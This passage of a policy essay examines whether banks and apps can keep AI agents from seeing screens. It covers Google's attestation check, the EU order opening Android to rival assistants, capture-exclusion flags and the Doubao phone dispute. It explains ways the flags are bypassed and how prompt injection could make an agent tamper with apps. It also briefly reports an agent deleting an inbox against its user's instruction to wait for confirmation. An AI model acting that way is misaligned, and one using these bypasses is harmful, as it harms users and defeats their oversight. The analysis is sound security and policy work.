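EFF argues that the check will let companies block people who use independent versions of Android, many of whom chose them to escape Google's data collection. It calls the check "every bit as bad as WEI was". The writer Cory Doctorow's *Google's new remote attestation scheme*, published on Pluralistic in June, makes the same argument in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent evidence.

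Google's requirements page supports the main part of the charge. *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged* (Kushnir, 2026) quotes it as requiring a "modern Android device with Google Play Services installed, or modern iPhone/iPad". Play Services is Google's own software, and many independent versions of Android leave it out. GrapheneOS can run a restricted copy, but Kushnir says that this does not pass. Apple's devices qualify, so the requirement does not simply favour Google's products. It also includes no condition about what visitors want to read or whether they block advertisements.

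The comparison with WEI is weaker on one point, because WEI would have reported on the device loading the page. The new check reports on the phone that scans the code, which may not be the device the visitor is browsing on. Someone with an approved phone could therefore keep an ad blocker on their laptop without the scan revealing it to the site. EFF's warning about ad blockers applies to WEI and to attestation in general, but much less to this check, which instead burdens people who have no approved phone.

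Kushnir, whose company sells a rival test, adds that Google learns from every successful scan which device visited which site. He infers this from the design and does not show what Google keeps. Anonymous attestation was meant to prevent such records, and a site that only checks whether a phone is genuine does not need to identify it.

### When the excluded party is an AI agent

The objection about lock-in applies almost unchanged to AI agents. Google makes Gemini, controls the Android framework that lets preloaded assistants operate other apps, and runs the check that decides which phones are acceptable. If banks and shops accepted only approved software, Gemini would already be part of it on many phones, while a small company would have to persuade each service to vet its agent. Schoen's point about costs applies more strongly to agents because their makers update them often, and a new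 version might need vetting again. The published complaints about reCAPTCHA do not show that Google has used the check to favour Gemini, but Schoen's argument does not depend on intent.

The objection that services could refuse disapproved software is weaker for agents. The bank customer with the wrong browser in 2003 was doing the same thing as every other customer. An agent may act without its owner watching, and one person can run hundreds of them, so a bank or a ticket seller may have reasons to treat agents differently that it never had with browsers. But attestation identifies devices and software, not who is using them. A person with GrapheneOS and no agent can fail Google's check, and a bot can pass if someone scans the code for it with an approved phone. Kushnir expects bot operators to buy approved phones for this purpose at about $30 each.

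Stallman's question about whose orders a computer follows applies to the agent as well as to the technology that blocks it. EFF argues that a browser is a "user agent", software that works for the person using it, and that people should be free to choose their own. An AI agent fits this description less well. It may send its owner's screen to the company that runs it, and prompt injection can make it serve an attacker. Such an attack does not change the agent's code, so a chip that records software fingerprints would report the same ones before and after. Both sides in 2003 assumed that a server able to identify a running program could roughly predict its behavior.

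The control objection depends on whether the owner can turn the protection off. EFF welcomed Signal's screenshot blocking in the same year it condemned Google's check. The positions are consistent because a Signal user can turn the blocking off, while someone whose phone fails Google's check cannot overrule it. Stallman's employee with the incriminating email could turn off Signal's protection and take the screenshot. If an app hides its window in the same way but has no such switch, the objection applies to it as much as it did to Palladium.

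Identification mostly affects people who don't use agents. They may have to prove something about themselves or their phones every time they visit a site, just to show that they are not bots. Anonymous attestation would help, but with complete anonymity, one approved phone could be used to approve thousands of automated visits. The pseudonyms in Brickell and colleagues' scheme would help limit this, because a site could count how often the same phone returned without learning whose it was.

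Owner override would suit agents fairly well in one respect, because it requires the owner to be physically present. An agent that can only click and type could not use it to hide itself, but an owner could use it to get a chosen agent past the bank. The bank would lose the power to refuse agents its customers want, and whether that is fair depends a good deal on who pays when something goes wrong. Schoen thought banks had no excuse for forcing attestation on customers, especially where customers bore some of the risk of fraud. If the bank has to refund the money, an owner who hides an agent is risking the bank's money.

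## The case for letting in the agent the owner chose

In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to AI assistants made by other companies. If a phone's owner agrees, these assistants will be able to read the screen and operate other apps, as Google's own Gemini does. The order applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use.

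The Commission aimed to protect competition, but its order also gives legal force to the broader view that an agent acting for a person should be able to see what that person sees.

### Why the owner's agent should see the screen

The simplest argument for this view is that once an app shows something to a person, its developer should have no further say in who helps that person read it. A phone's owner may already describe what is on the screen to a friend, photograph it or hand the phone to a relative. An agent that orders the owner's groceries uses information the owner already has to do something the owner could do by hand.

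The European Commission argues that some agents can already see the screen, and that Google chooses which ones. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission's questions and answers about the order, explains that Gemini can act in other apps and follow what the user is doing, while assistants that users install themselves mostly can't. *All for One and One for None*, an article on a Wolters Kluwer competition law blog, gives the example of the home button on Android phones. Holding it down opens Google's Circle to Search, which can read the contents of the screen, and no rival can use that button.

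*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a later article on the same Wolters Kluwer blog, divides an assistant's work into four stages: being called up by the user, understanding the situation, acting, and getting enough computing power to do so quickly. Google controls both Android and Gemini, so it could make fair competition unrealistic by holding rivals back at any one stage. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that this calls for rules set in advance, because an ordinary antitrust case can take a decade to produce a remedy.

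There is also a privacy argument for the order. At present, someone who wants an assistant to operate their apps has to use Gemini or whatever else the phone's maker installed. The Commission says users will be able to choose an assistant for its better privacy and security. They might choose one whose model runs entirely on the phone, since Google must let rival models use the phone's hardware under the same conditions as its own. Signal's objection that a local model could still build a profile of its user also applies to these assistants. But a user who distrusts one assistant could switch to another without giving up the features.

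### What the order covers

The order covers 11 features of Android. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass a certification process first.

| Feature | What a rival assistant gets | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Opens on top of the current app, with information about what the user is doing | No |
| Always-on wake word | Opens by voice, even when the display is off | No |
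| Centralised access to stored data | Can search data that apps keep on the phone and have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Uses screen contents, location and other signals to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receives a live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Performs tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
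| Screen automation | Operates other apps in a separate window while the user does something else | Yes |
| System integration | Changes settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Can call the AI models that come with Android | No |
| On-device model implementation | Runs its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keeps working when the user isn't looking at it | No |

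The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* describes the April draft of the order, under which assistants were to receive both screen content as an input for suggestions and information from the screen when a user called them up to translate or search for something. The draft had 13 features. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 in the final version, apparently because it treats access to Google's own apps as a separate item.

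Google must provide free access, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. Access must work as well for rivals as it does for Google, without unnecessarily cumbersome settings, and Google can't limit it to the user's default assistant. When Google adds something to one of the 11 features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time.

Google must include the measures in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) calls the decision legally binding, although this type of proceeding can't lead to a fine.

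On 28 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's argument that Android is already open to other services. The challenge does not by itself suspend the decision.

### Whether an app can refuse

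The Commission gives app developers a say over some of these features. An assistant can search an app's stored data only if the developer shares it, and can perform ready-made tasks only if the developer offers them. For screen automation, context-aware intelligence and ambient data, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. An assistant may therefore still be able to press the buttons in an app that offers no ready-made tasks, if the user has agreed.

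The Commission's explanation does not mention protected windows. A bank may still set the flag, because the order binds Google and not the bank. Google must give rivals what it gives Gemini, so under that duty they can ask to read a protected window only if Gemini can read it. The order stops Google from favouring its own agent, but it doesn't entitle an owner to overrule every app that blocks agents.

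The same reasoning applies to the opt-out that Whittaker wants for developers. Google could probably offer one without breaching the duty of equal treatment, as long as the opt-out also shut out Gemini. A shop that chose to admit only Gemini would be a harder case, because Google's rivals would be locked out even though Google had not refused them.

The flag itself serves whoever sets it, including an exam candidate who hides a window from a remote supervisor.

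The owner's consent is a weaker basis for access when the screen shows other people's words. Several of the Commission's examples involve chats. In one, an assistant finds a flight number when the user's partner asks for it in a message, and in another, it suggests a restaurant while the user is chatting with a friend. To do this, the assistant has to read what the partner or friend wrote. The Commission notes that EU data protection law still applies, but it asks for consent only from the user. Signal's objection on behalf of people at the other end of a conversation therefore applies to these assistants as much as to Gemini.

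### Access that malware wants

In August, two of Google's Android security managers replied to the order in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), a post signed by twelve outside security specialists. The managers welcomed the certification process but objected that it does not cover ambient data, the live stream from the screen, camera and microphone. Google must therefore offer that stream to any app. They wrote that hidden, continuous access of this kind is "precisely the capability that malware authors covet and exploit".

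The word "hidden" is open to dispute, because the Commission allows rivals this access only under the same consent and awareness conditions as Google. Android could therefore show a notice whenever any assistant, including Gemini, was watching the screen. The rest of the objection is sound. The order lets Google vet assistants before they can press buttons but not before they can watch the screen, and an assistant can steal a passcode just by watching. The Commission also lets Google vet assistants that use screen contents to make suggestions, but an app that failed that check could apparently get the same contents through ambient data.

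Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said in July that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of the data they share (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*). The safeguards the Commission has described don't justify that much confidence about ambient data.

Apple (2026) raised similar objections in its May response to the draft. The order doesn't apply to Apple, which wants to keep the Commission from imposing the same measures on the iPhone. Apple argues that a modern phone isolates each app, so an attacker who takes over one app gets only what is inside it. It says an app that can control other apps breaks that isolation. Apple also argues that if every assistant may send screen contents to the cloud, a phone can no longer treat such traffic as a sign of an attack.

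Apple cites several examples of the danger. The Vultur trojan recorded victims' screens so that criminals could watch what they typed. In a competition reported in March 2026, all 13 leading AI models tested followed instructions hidden in ordinary emails, documents or code. An agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, who had told it to wait for confirmation.

These cases show that access to the screen is dangerous when a criminal has it or an agent goes wrong, but not that an assistant is safe because the phone's maker picked it. The Doubao assistant came built into a phone and still forwarded a verification code unchecked. Apple's account of how attackers get access today also weakens its case a little. Attackers have to trick a person into installing malware and granting it permission, and they would still need that permission under the order. The order would make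 such requests more common, though, and people who see them often may grant them with less thought.

Google and Apple both argue that outside developers have less incentive than a platform's owner to protect users. Google's earlier response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, says that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access. A small company therefore can't get that access unless a phone maker agrees to work with it. George Colville, of the campaign group Open Markets Europe, argues that the two companies are recasting a competition rule as a security threat. In a 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, he warns that Google's conflict of interest calls for scepticism. He was writing about a separate order to share search data, but his point also applies here, because Google would lose an advantage for Gemini if it lost this argument.

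The conflict of interest doesn't make the security claims false. Some of the outside signatories work for firms that test or certify products, so they too have a commercial interest in how much vetting the rules require. Most of the figures in Google's post, such as the $442 billion lost to scams in a year, are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure fraud in general, not fraud by screen-reading agents.

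### Apple's alternative

Apple proposes that outside assistants send requests to an agent built into the operating system instead of seeing the screen or operating apps directly. The agent would carry out the requests and return only the data the assistant needed for the task, a principle Apple calls least privilege. The operating system could take any screenshots itself and leave out sensitive parts of the screen.

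This would protect the passcode well. If a customer asked an outside assistant to pay a bill, the built-in agent could open the bank's app, enter the code and report that the payment had gone through, without the assistant ever seeing the code. This arrangement could also resist some kinds of prompt injection, because the assistant would not read text an attacker had placed on the screen, although the built-in agent still would.

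But the platform's owner would decide what every rival could learn and do. Apple says developers could then compete on the quality of their AI, but a rival would lose the advantage of reading a whole page, which might let it do things the built-in agent had no instructions for. The proposal also wouldn't improve privacy for people who distrust Apple or Google, because the platform's agent would still read the screen.

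### The user's way round

Google's other main complaint is about consent. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that, even for the features that allow certification, Google must let users bypass the check and grant powers such as screen automation to any app. They call this kind of loophole "a gift to scammers". The Commission describes the same principle more favourably, saying that users will always be able to consent to any of the features for an assistant they install.

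This is close to Schoen's owner override and has the same weak point. A scammer who can persuade a victim to transfer money can probably also get them to approve a consent screen. Apple argues that the problem grows when several apps hold permissions that interact, because users can't work out what they have agreed to in total.

Removing the bypass would protect people from some scams, but it would also let the certifiers decide which agents anyone in the EU could use. A programmer who wrote an agent for their own phone would have to get it certified before using it. A waiting period before an uncertified agent could start might help, since scammers depend on hurrying their victims. The Commission's ban on unnecessary obstacles may allow this, though Google would have to show that the delay was needed.

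### Who certifies the agents

Google's critics have the opposite worry about certification, that it gives control back to the company the Commission set out to restrain. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to a rival, because they cover what an assistant can perceive and do. A rival can't match Gemini on these features until it is certified.

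The process works as follows:

1. Google publishes draft terms by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment on them.
2. Google publishes the final terms by 1 May 2027 and begins accepting applications.
3. Google or an independent certifier assesses each assistant and has four weeks to reach a decision.

The criteria may cover privacy, security and the integrity of the system. They must be objective, and Google may not add commercial requirements.

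Google and Wolters Kluwer describe Google's role in certification very differently. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that an app could get access through an outside certifier with no oversight by Google. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals against those decisions. Wolters Kluwer adds that Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users severe and immediate harm. Both accounts may be accurate as far as they go, if Google has no part in individual approvals but considerable power before and after them. On Wolters Kluwer's reading, though, Google already has much of the authority over suspension and revocation that its managers ask for.

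The criteria leave a lot to judgement. Wolters Kluwer quotes a requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". No current method can prove that an agent will resist prompt injection, so whoever applies this test will have to decide how much resistance is enough. If Google sets a standard that Gemini itself would fail, the certification process could exclude every rival while appearing to be about safety. Holding Gemini to the same test and publishing the results would help prevent this.

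Wolters Kluwer also finds the process hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple. In March 2025, in a case about devices that connect to iPhones, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not justify restrictions merely by saying that it did not trust other companies. Several of the new criteria are matters of trust, such as whether a developer keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than accessories. That distinction seems reasonable, because an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, could be tricked into emptying a bank account.

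Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Google is applying the rules fairly. The draft required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, but the final measures require one only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Many of the measures also specify results, whereas the draft specified programming interfaces that developers could have tested themselves.

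The time limit and the independent certifiers make this process more open than the present system, in which an assistant gets deep access only if the phone's maker chooses it. The bypass also lets a rival that fails certification reach users who are willing to take an extra step. Without the bypass, critics would be largely right to call Google the gatekeeper.

### Software that already reads the screen for its user

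Screen readers are the oldest precedent for an agent that reads its user's screen. They speak the text on a display or send it to a Braille device so that a blind person can use it. They read passcodes and private messages too, because the user may have no other way to read them.

Capture-exclusion flags affect some accessibility aids more than others. Screen readers work mainly from the accessibility tree, which the flag doesn't remove, so a blind customer can still hear the passcode in a bank's protected window if the bank's developers have labelled it properly. Aids that work from a picture of the screen are more likely to fail. Signal has warned that its flag may interfere with magnifiers, and a tool that recognises text in images can't read a blank one. People turn to text recognition when an app's tree is incomplete, so the flag does the most harm in apps that were already hard to use.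 It also blanks the window when a disabled person shares their screen with a remote helper, since Android has no way to distinguish a helper from the scammers the flag is meant to stop.

AI agents can also be accessibility aids. Someone who can't use their hands may want an agent to fill in a form, and a blind person may want one to describe a button that has no label. For these users, a rule that admits screen readers but refuses agents wrongly blocks a useful aid.

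Thieves want the same access. Apple's submission describes SharkBot, a banking trojan that used Android's accessibility functions to read other apps, intercept two-factor codes and fill in the fields for fraudulent transfers. It also cites a March 2026 report by the security company Malwarebytes on Google's new limits on those functions in Advanced Protection, an optional Android mode for people at high risk of attack. In test versions of Android 17, turning on the mode blocked every app that did not count as an accessibility tool from using the functions. Google's definition includes screen readers, Braille software and tools for controlling a phone by voice or with switches, but not assistants or automation apps, even if a disabled person relies on one.

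App developers can make a similar distinction. Since Android 14, they have been able to mark parts of a screen so that only apps declared as accessibility tools can read them. This comes close to what Whittaker wants, a way to refuse agents without refusing screen readers. The protection relies on honest declarations. Google reviews them for apps in its own store, but malware from elsewhere could make a false one.

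These limits protect people from trojans, but they also block the access that independent agents have been using. Meta's Muse reads apps through accessibility permissions, so it would presumably stop working on a phone with the new protection switched on. Gemini doesn't need those permissions because it operates apps through Google's own framework. The Commission's order should open that framework to certified rivals by August 2027. Until then, people who turn on Android's strongest protection may be able to use only the agent their phone's maker installed.

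## Do protected windows stay hidden?

An app that sets a capture-exclusion flag relies on the operating system to keep its window out of screenshots. Windows and Android usually do so, but recent versions of macOS often don't, and iPhones have no such flag. Even where the flag works, it hides only the window's image, so an agent may still read the text through the accessibility tree.

### How Windows leaves a window out

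Each program on a Windows PC draws its own windows, and the Desktop Window Manager combines them into the picture on the monitor. A screenshot program asks Windows for a copy of that picture. IOActive, a security company that analysed the flag in 2026, describes how the flag changes the copy:

1. The app asks Windows to keep one of its windows out of captures. Windows accepts this request only from the program that owns the window.
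2. The Desktop Window Manager goes on sending the complete picture, including that window, to the monitor.
3. When a capture program asks for a frame, the Desktop Window Manager builds one for it and leaves the window out.

According to IOActive, the flag hides a window's contents from the Print Screen key, Windows' Snipping Tool, and screen sharing in Zoom, Teams and Google Meet. An agent that takes ordinary screenshots can't see those contents either. The flag doesn't change what is in the window or stop capture programs from running.

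With the older version of the flag, the capture shows a black rectangle in place of the window, which reveals that something was hidden, how big it was and, in a recording, how long it stayed open. With the newer version, the capture shows the desktop behind the window, as if the app weren't running. This is more discreet, but it could mislead an agent that clicks on what it sees. The window is still on the monitor and still receives clicks, so an agent trying to open a file on the desktop might press a button in a banking app instead.

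The flag protects only the window it is set on. Menus, dialogs and notifications are often separate windows, and each starts out unprotected. If a banking app protects its main window but shows the passcode in a pop-up, a screenshot will still capture the passcode.

### What Microsoft promises

Microsoft describes the flag in two ways that are hard to reconcile. On the flag's reference page, Microsoft contrasts it with security features and copy protection, and guarantees nothing. In its guidance on Recall, Microsoft calls the same setting "This DRM flag" and tells makers of remote-desktop programs that a flagged window "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application". *Disable Microsoft Recall by default*, a forum post advising companies to switch Recall off, reproduces the passage. jlund cited Microsoft's "DRM flag" wording when explaining Signal's choice.

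IOActive reconciles the two by reading the flag narrowly, as a way to keep windows out of casual captures and Recall on a computer whose user isn't trying to defeat it. That describes the flag fairly, but the Recall guidance goes further, because "any other screenshot application" includes programs that don't use the functions the flag covers. Microsoft is more careful about a similar protection for the Windows desktops it rents out. *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* warns that the feature works through standard operating system functions and is no substitute for DRM. IOActive recommends that warning as a model for other companies.

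IOActive complains that vendors advertise the flag as "screenshot protection" and that businesses buying the software then treat the risk of leaked data as dealt with. Companies have a better defence against Recall than the flag, because Microsoft removes Recall by default from computers that an organisation manages, and administrators can set a policy to keep it off. The flag is most useful against Recall on home computers, which have no administrator to do this.

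### Who gets past the Windows flag

IOActive sorts the people who can defeat the flag by how much access they have.

Some ways of capturing a protected window, such as a phone camera or a remote connection, need no special access because the flag doesn't cover them. According to IOActive, a Remote Desktop session can bypass the Desktop Window Manager, so a window missing from a local screenshot may appear in full to the person at the other end. Some remote-assistance programs, screen-mirroring programs and virtual displays have the same effect, and virtual machines without graphics acceleration can too. IOActive believes most real leaks happen in these ways, though it gives no figures.

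In the remote and virtual set-ups the flag fails open, because Windows reports no problem to the app.

Taha Draidia, an IOActive consultant, tested what someone who can run code in the user's session could do to Signal's Windows app. He first tried to switch off the app's screen-capture protection from a separate program. Windows blocked this, even when the program had administrator rights, because it checks only whether the program owns the window. Code running inside Signal's own process passed the check and switched off the protection with no error message or visible change. This was possible because Windows doesn't enforce separation between programs run by the same user.

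An AI agent that writes and runs its own scripts has this access in principle, but one that can only take screenshots and click does not. To use the access, the agent would have to tamper with another program. Ordinary tasks don't require that, but an attacker who had taken over the agent through prompt injection might want the agent to do it. The flag's protection therefore depends on the limits on what code the agent can run.

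Someone who controls the display driver or the operating system's kernel can capture a protected window without removing the flag. Windows applies the flag while assembling the copy for capture programs, and driver-level software can get the picture without that step. An installed agent rarely has this much control, but the company that runs a remote agent's machine can have it.

Developers can detect some of these failures. Windows doesn't protect every kind of window, so IOActive advises apps to check that the original request for protection succeeded. Any program can read a window's current setting, so an app can also keep checking its own and blank the passcode if the setting has changed. Neither check would detect a remote session that ignores the setting. IOActive also suggests showing a secret only briefly and only when the user asks for it, which suits a passcode well. It also suggests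 a watermark that identifies the session, which could help a company trace a photographed document but would be little use against a thief who uses a passcode within minutes.

### Android's flag

Android's flag, FLAG_SECURE, works similarly. *Android Secure Surfaces*, a blog post by the developer xckevin, explains that the flag marks the window's layer of the screen image as secure. The component that combines the layers sends all of them to the phone's display, but in screen captures it skips the marked layers and leaves black in their place. The same rule applies to the thumbnails in the list of recent apps.

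Android also limits which apps can capture the screen without asking. The Android Open Source Project's *Restricted screen reading* explains that, up to Android 9, a phone's maker could give silent capture permissions to any app it had installed with special privileges. Since Android 10, only apps with the system's own signature can have them. Every other app has to ask the user each time through a dialog. Even with consent, protected windows come out black in the capture.

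Android itself always has access to what protected windows show. A comment in its source code, in a copy kept by the e Foundation, which develops a privacy-focused version of Android, describes an exception for the animation that plays when a phone rotates. The system takes a screenshot that includes protected windows, but doesn't save the image or let it leave the system process. According to the comment, when the system takes a screenshot for the assistant, "we mostly want to omit secure layers". So a built-in assistant gets a black rectangle because Android's developers chose to hide protected windows from it. The rule applies to every app a user can download, but the company that builds the phone's software can change it.

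Researchers and toolmakers have reported several gaps in Android's protection.

- CommonsWare's *PSA* (2016) warned developers that many pop-up elements did not inherit the flag from the screen they belonged to. Their contents leaked into screenshots, recordings and Now on Tap, a Google assistant feature of the time that read the screen. xckevin reports that developers still have to protect dialogs and pop-up windows separately.
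- xckevin also reports that some phone makers' versions of Android can ignore the flag in certain conditions. This rests on one developer's account.
- Micro Focus' *Android secure layout*, a help page for a tool that lets testers operate phones remotely, shows an older gap that has since closed. On Android 8 to 11, the remote view included protected windows. From Android 12, the tester gets a message that the window is secure. To see the contents, the tester needs a copy of the app without the flag.

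Android's flag works better than the Windows one against an agent that the owner has installed. Android keeps each app in its own sandbox, so a downloaded agent can't run code inside a banking app, as Draidia did inside Signal, unless someone has taken full control of the phone. An owner who has done that can defeat the flag, but few have.

### Macs and iPhones

Mac apps have had an equivalent setting for years, but it doesn't block newer capture software. The best evidence is from Electron, the toolkit that Signal and many other companies use to build their desktop apps. According to its documentation, "due to an intentional change in macOS", newer Mac programs will capture a window even when its app has turned on content protection. These programs use ScreenCaptureKit, Apple's current framework for recording the screen.

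Developers have reported the same thing on Apple's developer forum. In July 2025, one wrote that a window with the flag set still appeared in captures on macOS 15.4. A later post in the forum on ScreenCaptureKit describes the same behaviour on macOS 26.3.1, and its writer asks whether a company that manages its employees' Macs can stop apps from capturing a particular window some other way.

Apple may not have intended all of this. In the thread *ScreenCaptureKit sample initially omits application with NSWindowSharingType NSWindowSharingNone*, a developer compared two of Apple's own programs. QuickTime, the Mac's built-in recorder, captured a protected window immediately. Apple's sample program left the window out at first, then included it after the user changed an unrelated setting. An Apple engineer replied that the company's teams needed to investigate and that a fix might require changes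 to Apple's software. Either way, an app can't rely on protection that may depend on which program is recording and which settings its user has changed.

The Mac's flag can also leave a window exposed without the developer noticing. The setting still exists and older capture software may still respect it, so a developer who tests with an old program could wrongly conclude that it works. Such programs are likely to become less common. One developer reports that on macOS 27 an older capture function returns only a grey image of the desktop background, and that Apple's documentation directs developers to ScreenCaptureKit. Someone who wants to keep a passcode from an agent on a Mac has to rely on the Screen Recording permission, which is controlled by the Mac's owner, not the bank.

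Apple gives iPhone developers even less. In *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, a 2026 forum thread, a developer of a private messaging app asked how to protect chats and customer details, and an Apple support engineer answered that no public function prevents screenshots. An iPhone app can be notified of a screenshot, but only after the phone has saved the image. It can also detect a recording in progress and cover its own contents, but the recording may already include whatever was on the screen when it began.

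Many apps hide their contents anyway by using a feature of password fields, which iPhones leave out of screenshots. The engineer called this a side effect that Apple hasn't documented and could change without notice. They would not say whether Apple's app reviewers would accept it, but noted that Apple's rules require developers to use functions for their intended purposes. Signal blocks screenshots on iPhones, so apps can evidently block them for now.

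Apple has given other apps a simpler way to record an iPhone's screen. According to Apple's *ScreenCaptureKit* documentation, the framework came to iPhones and iPads with iOS 27. An app needs the user's permission and should let them choose what to share through Apple's own menu, but it can then keep capturing in the background. In *Broadcast Extension deprecation in iOS 28*, an Apple engineer confirms that this is now the way to share an iPhone's screen. An installed agent could use the framework to watch another app, but not to tap anything in it.

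### The text behind the picture

The flag takes effect when the system copies the finished image for a capture program. Other programs read the accessibility tree through a separate channel, without a screenshot.

Orlov's *How apps hide windows from screen capture* confirms that neither the Windows flag nor the Mac one affects what can be read through accessibility permission. Orlov works on a job-interview assistant that uses the flag to hide its hints from interviewers, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate the flag's weakness. An agent with accessibility permission can therefore read the exact digits of a passcode as text, even when its screenshot of the same window is blank.

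Android developers can close this route separately by marking sensitive parts of the screen, which hides them from apps not declared as accessibility tools. Manuel and Clifford (2025), in *Enhancing Android security*, a post on Google's developer blog, explain that these apps can't operate the marked parts either. An agent blocked this way couldn't read the passcode or press a marked "Confirm payment" button. Google recommends marking login pages, payment screens and anything that shows personal or financial data.

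Many apps get the protection automatically. Some already refuse taps when another app has drawn something over them, to stop apps from tricking people into pressing hidden buttons. Android now treats parts of the screen with this defence as sensitive too. An engineer at Revolut, a financial app, says in the post that the company had built its own defence against malware that abuses accessibility functions and can now gradually retire it.

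An app could still evade the marking by falsely claiming to be an accessibility tool. Manuel and Clifford say Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, will block such an app on users' phones. This extends the check beyond the store, but works only if the scanner recognises the app.

A bank's Android app therefore needs both protections, because the marking doesn't block screenshots and the flag doesn't hide text in the accessibility tree. With both in place, an agent installed on an unmodified phone should be unable to capture an image of the passcode or read its text, while a customer's screen reader can still speak it.

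### The Doubao phone

These protections are much less certain to work against an agent that is part of the phone's own software. The Doubao phone became a public test of this in December 2025. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built its Doubao Mobile Assistant into the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE that went on sale on 1 December only to developers and people in the industry. Owners could ask the assistant aloud to book a table, compare orders across shopping apps or reply to a message, and it would move between apps to do so.

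Within two days, apps were blocking the assistant. In *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, an article from the financial news service Yicai, Lv, Li and Zheng write that several owners reported being logged out of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, when the assistant tried to use it. WeChat told them that the login environment was abnormal. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank showed warnings asking customers to turn the assistant off before continuing.

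WeChat said that it had taken no specific action and that its existing security measures might have been responsible. This is plausible because, as Zou and colleagues explain, an agent has no standard way to prove its identity to an app. The app can't tell the agent from malware that is operating the phone, so security checks designed to catch malware also catch the agent. Developers can then weaken the checks, which helps real malware, or leave them in place and shut the agent out. Zou and colleagues also point out a commercial motive to block agents, since they let people use an app without seeing its advertisements and recommendations. Both explanations fit what the owners described.

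Technicians quoted by Lv and colleagues said the assistant's power came from a permission to inject taps and keystrokes, which phone makers normally reserve for their own system components. Doubao's team replied on the social network Weibo that this involved no hacking. It said that the user had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone, that the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity, and that ByteDance would not store screen contents in the cloud to train its models.

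The dispute then moved to protected windows. People posted videos claiming that the assistant read the screen image directly from graphics memory instead of using the usual screenshot function, and that it used a separate permission to capture windows that apps had marked as secure, such as the on-screen keyboards for typing bank passwords. ByteDance denied this on 13 December. According to GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025), the company said that the assistant used Android's native screenshot function, obeyed the secure flag and could not capture a bank's keyboard. ByteDance also said that the assistant took screenshots only after a user gave it an instruction, and that it deleted the cloud copies when the task was finished.

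Zou and colleagues' analysis, published two months later, lists both disputed permissions among those the assistant's components may use. That supports the premise of the accusation but doesn't contradict the denial, since software can hold a permission without using it. Their experiments don't settle the matter either, because they tested how the assistant handled fake apps, phishing links and a message with a verification code in it, not whether it read protected windows.

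If ByteDance's account is accurate, the flag worked on the Doubao phone because ByteDance chose to respect it. A bank could not have confirmed this from its own app, and an update could have changed it. The banks' warnings depended on noticing the assistant and asking the customer to switch it off, so they did not rely on ByteDance's restraint in the same way. Zou and colleagues describe Honor's YOYO as another assistant that works with system privileges.

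### Android's official route for assistants

Google's Computer Control framework, which Gemini uses, lets built-in assistants operate other apps. According to Google's developer guide, Android asks the user before an assistant first operates an app. The assistant can then request up to six apps for a session and use them one after another, and only one session can run at a time. Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends taps. The assistant can return control to the user, for example to confirm a payment.

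This improves on the Doubao arrangement because the system, rather than the assistant, asks the user for consent and launches the session. But as of May 2026, Google's guide doesn't mention protected windows, so it's unclear from the guide whether the assistant can see them. Developers don't have to change their app for an assistant to use it, and the guide describes no way for them to refuse.

Other evidence is mixed. The guide compares the virtual display to casting, and Android normally keeps a protected window off a screen that a phone is casting to. Android's code for virtual devices, in another file kept by the e Foundation, checks for protected windows on any virtual display that isn't marked as secure. If Android treats Computer Control's display this way, the assistant would get nothing from a bank's protected page and would have to hand over to the customer. But Google also calls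 that display "secure". If Google is using the word in Android's technical sense, the system would draw protected windows there as it does on the phone's own screen, but it wouldn't if Google only means that the display is well isolated. Even a window drawn there could come out black in the assistant's screenshots.

Adding one sentence to the guide would resolve this for banks and for the rival assistants due to get Gemini's level of access in the EU.

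### Which observers the flag stops

For the bank's passcode, the answer depends on the observer.

| Observer | Does the flag hide the passcode? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot feature | Yes, from Recall | Microsoft continuing to make Recall respect the flag |
| Installed agent | Usually from screenshots on Windows and Android, but not dependably on a Mac | The capture function the agent uses, and whether it can read the accessibility tree or run code |
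| Built-in agent | ByteDance says yes for Doubao; Google doesn't say for Computer Control | The companies that make the phone and the assistant |
| Remote agent | Not reliably | The operator's choice of system and connection |
| Camera | No | Nothing the app can set |

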